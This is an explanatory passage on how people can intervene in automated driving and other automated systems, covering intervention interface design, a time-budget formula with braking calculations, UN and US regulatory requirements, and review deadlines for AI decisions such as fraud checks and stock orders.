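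Some lorry drivers switch off the emergency braking assistant near motorway entrances, because cars merging closely in front make it brake unnecessarily. They may then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time and signals when it is active again. If drivers press the button at every entrance, engineers should change the software instead of leaving drivers to correct it each time.

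The proposal sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require. At the lowest level, a person pauses the automation, for example until a group of children has passed. Above that, the person controls the process in detail for a while, or changes a threshold for the present situation. The upper levels cover experimenting with settings, planning a future change, and adjusting several connected processes at once. These upper levels suit a heating system better than a car about to crash, because they depend on planning and watching the results.

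Herrmann also wants people to be able to correct a vehicle's sensing, deciding or acting separately. If a parking car is about to roll onto the roots of a tree, the driver could stand in front of the tree so that the sensors register an obstacle, tell the car to reverse sooner, or trigger only the change of direction. The interface should show who is in control and when the intervention starts and ends, and it should let people undo the intervention. It should also record interventions so that engineers can see which corrections recur.

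Automatic resumption solves the lorry driver's problem, but it can also undo a necessary intervention. If a driver steers away from a motorcyclist the software has not recognised, a car that resumes after a fixed time may steer back towards the rider. The intervention has to last until the danger has passed or the driver hands control back. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, and says that experiments are difficult because interventions address rare problems that researchers cannot easily reproduce. The pedestrian and motorway experiments show that researchers can at least test parts of such an interface.

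### Making the answer fit the time available

A command is useful only if the person can give it before the car has to act. This condition can be written as

n + d + e + m ≤ B

where n is the time the person needs to notice the problem, d the time to decide, e the time to enter the command, m the time the car needs to carry it out safely, and B the time budget. A better button or touchscreen mainly shortens e. In Kuribayashi and colleagues' experiment, the method of input made no significant difference to how soon people responded, presumably because they spent most of the time noticing and deciding.

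If the total is too long, the car can gain time by slowing down. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 metres a second towards an object 120 metres ahead has 53 metres, or 2.7 seconds, to spare before it must start a comfortable stop at 3 m/s². If it slows down as soon as it asks for help, it keeps those 53 metres, because slowing does part of the braking that a stop would require anyway. It then uses them up at a lower speed. If the car slows from speed v to speed w at a deceleration b, and has a spare distance s, the person has

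T = (v − w)/b + s/w

seconds to answer before the car must brake to a stop.

| What the car does while it waits | Time to answer |
|---|---|
| Stays at 72 km/h | 2.7 s |
| Slows to 36 km/h | 8.7 s |
| Slows to 18 km/h | 15.7 s |

An operator who needs eight seconds to respond would be far too late at the original speed but could respond in time at 36 km/h. If the object turned out to be harmless, the trip would take about five seconds longer, including the time to speed up again. That delay matters little on an empty city street, but on a busy motorway, halving the speed could cause a rear-end crash, so the car would have to slow more gently, which gives the operator less extra time, or request help earlier.

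To allow eight seconds without slowing, the car would have to detect the object from 227 metres away. This is easy when the object is the end of the approved road, which a map already shows, but much harder when it is a person standing beside a parked van. Kuribayashi and colleagues warn that current recognition range may be too short even for their six-second request.

The time budget also has to suit slow responders. In Walch and colleagues' experiment, a participant two standard deviations slower than average would take about 15 seconds to choose by speech. With the announcement, the total is 19 seconds, over the stated budget of 18. A sensible design therefore allows for late or missing answers and never treats silence as approval. The car should already be following a plan that is acceptable without an answer, as the car in the experiment was when it prepared to stop.

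What counts as acceptable depends on where the car is. On a motorway, a car that may need to stop should send the operator a request while it can still reach the hard shoulder.

Sometimes no amount of planning can give the operator enough time to intervene, as with the sudden steering fault that left 1.73 seconds. The car then has to make the correction itself, and engineers can examine afterwards what it did.

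None of this helps in a silent failure, because the car neither requests help nor slows down. If the driver sees that the planned path runs through a pedestrian, the best command is the brake pedal, which every car already has. Pressing it takes a single movement, with no menu, and slows the car even if the software still classifies the road as clear.

### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, gives the driver time to respond to a takeover request and makes the car responsible for what happens in the meantime. When the car issues the request, it must automatically suspend any film or other non-driving activity on its built-in displays. If the driver does not take over, the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as stopping in its lane or on the hard shoulder. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change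 lanes during this manoeuvre.

The regulation also leaves the most urgent decisions to the car rather than the driver. The car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle without help. At speeds up to 60 km/h, it must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in clear view and crosses in front of it at walking pace. It performs an emergency manoeuvre when braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a collision. But the driver can override the system at any time, so a frightened driver can still interrupt a correct manoeuvre, as some did in Homma and colleagues' experiments.

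Level 2 systems come under UN Regulation No. 171, which took effect in September 2024. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems do not completely take over the driving task, and the driver remains responsible.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The corresponding UN regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

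According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, the new framework separates systems that rely on a person to take over from those that do not. A system that relies on a person must check that they are ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". A proposed correction to the draft regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), concerns whether someone's gaze is on the area relevant to driving, so the readiness check may include where the person is looking. However, drivers on the Swedish test track looked straight at an obstacle and still hit it.

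Under the European Union rules on EUR-Lex, systems for checking a driver's availability should not apply to fully automated vehicles, which do not need a driver.

American guidance is less binding. The US road safety regulator published *Human Factors Design Guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving* (Campbell, Brown and colleagues, 2018) as advice that represents only its writers' views. It covers messages about the car's current mode, transfers of control and the choice between sight, sound and touch. It also describes several principles for dividing work between people and machines. The oldest, which Level 2 driving does not meet, is to automate a function only if the machine can do it completely and will not suddenly need human help.

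Another principle is to give people and machines the work each does better. People are good at judgement and improvisation, and machines at fast, repetitive responses. Kuribayashi and colleagues' design follows this closely: a person judges the pedestrian's intentions, and the car handles short-range braking. Campbell and colleagues also mention systems that shift work back and forth as conditions change, but caution that frequent switching between automatic and manual control can worsen performance. Commands reduce that switching because the car keeps driving while the person corrects it.

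### Oversight of other autonomous systems

People who supervise other automated systems also need to act in time. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as the ability to make informed choices soon enough to influence what an AI system does. Herrmann applies the same idea of intervention to software that orders stock, schedules repairs or investigates suspected benefit fraud. In each case, a designer can ask which step went wrong, what the person needs to see to correct it, and what the system should do until they answer.

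One of Herrmann's examples shows how a safe default can make waiting useful. Software predicts that a factory pump will fail and recommends replacing it. The operator suspects a false alarm, so she lets the pump run but keeps a spare ready, which limits the harm from waiting, as slowing down does for the car. She can replace the pump quickly if it fails, and she learns something about the software if it doesn't.

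But few of these systems have a deadline as clear as an approaching collision. A driver can see the obstacle getting closer, while a wrong decision about benefits may harm people for months before anyone notices a pattern. The deadline in such cases is the last moment when someone can still easily reverse the action, such as just before an order is dispatched or a claim is paid. Designers have to identify that moment themselves, and there may be no single one when the harm is slow or scattered.

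The reviewer may also have no independent information to check the decision against. A driver can compare the planned path with the road, but someone checking an automated fraud decision may see only the file the software assembled, and so can't tell if a document is missing. Showing the software's plan and reasons will not help much unless the reviewer can also consult the original records or speak to the person concerned.

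Stopping can be unsafe. A car can usually wait at the kerb, but pausing a payment may leave somebody without money for rent, and switching off a medical device may be worse than letting it run imperfectly. Designers have to work out the cautious default separately for each use.

Liu and Xu propose dividing decisions by risk, leaving routine ones to the AI and reserving the most dangerous for people. Emergency braking does not fit this rule, because waiting for approval would increase the danger. When a decision is both serious and urgent, people have to decide beforehand what the system may do and test how well it does it. Serious decisions that can wait are much better suited to individual approval.

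Even when nothing is urgent, a reviewer can run out of time because there is too much to check. Suppose that a warehouse system prepares 30 orders at two o'clock, the supplier dispatches them at five, and a proper review of each takes ten minutes. One person can check only 18 in that time, so the company has to decide beforehand whether the other 12 will wait until the next day or go out unchecked.
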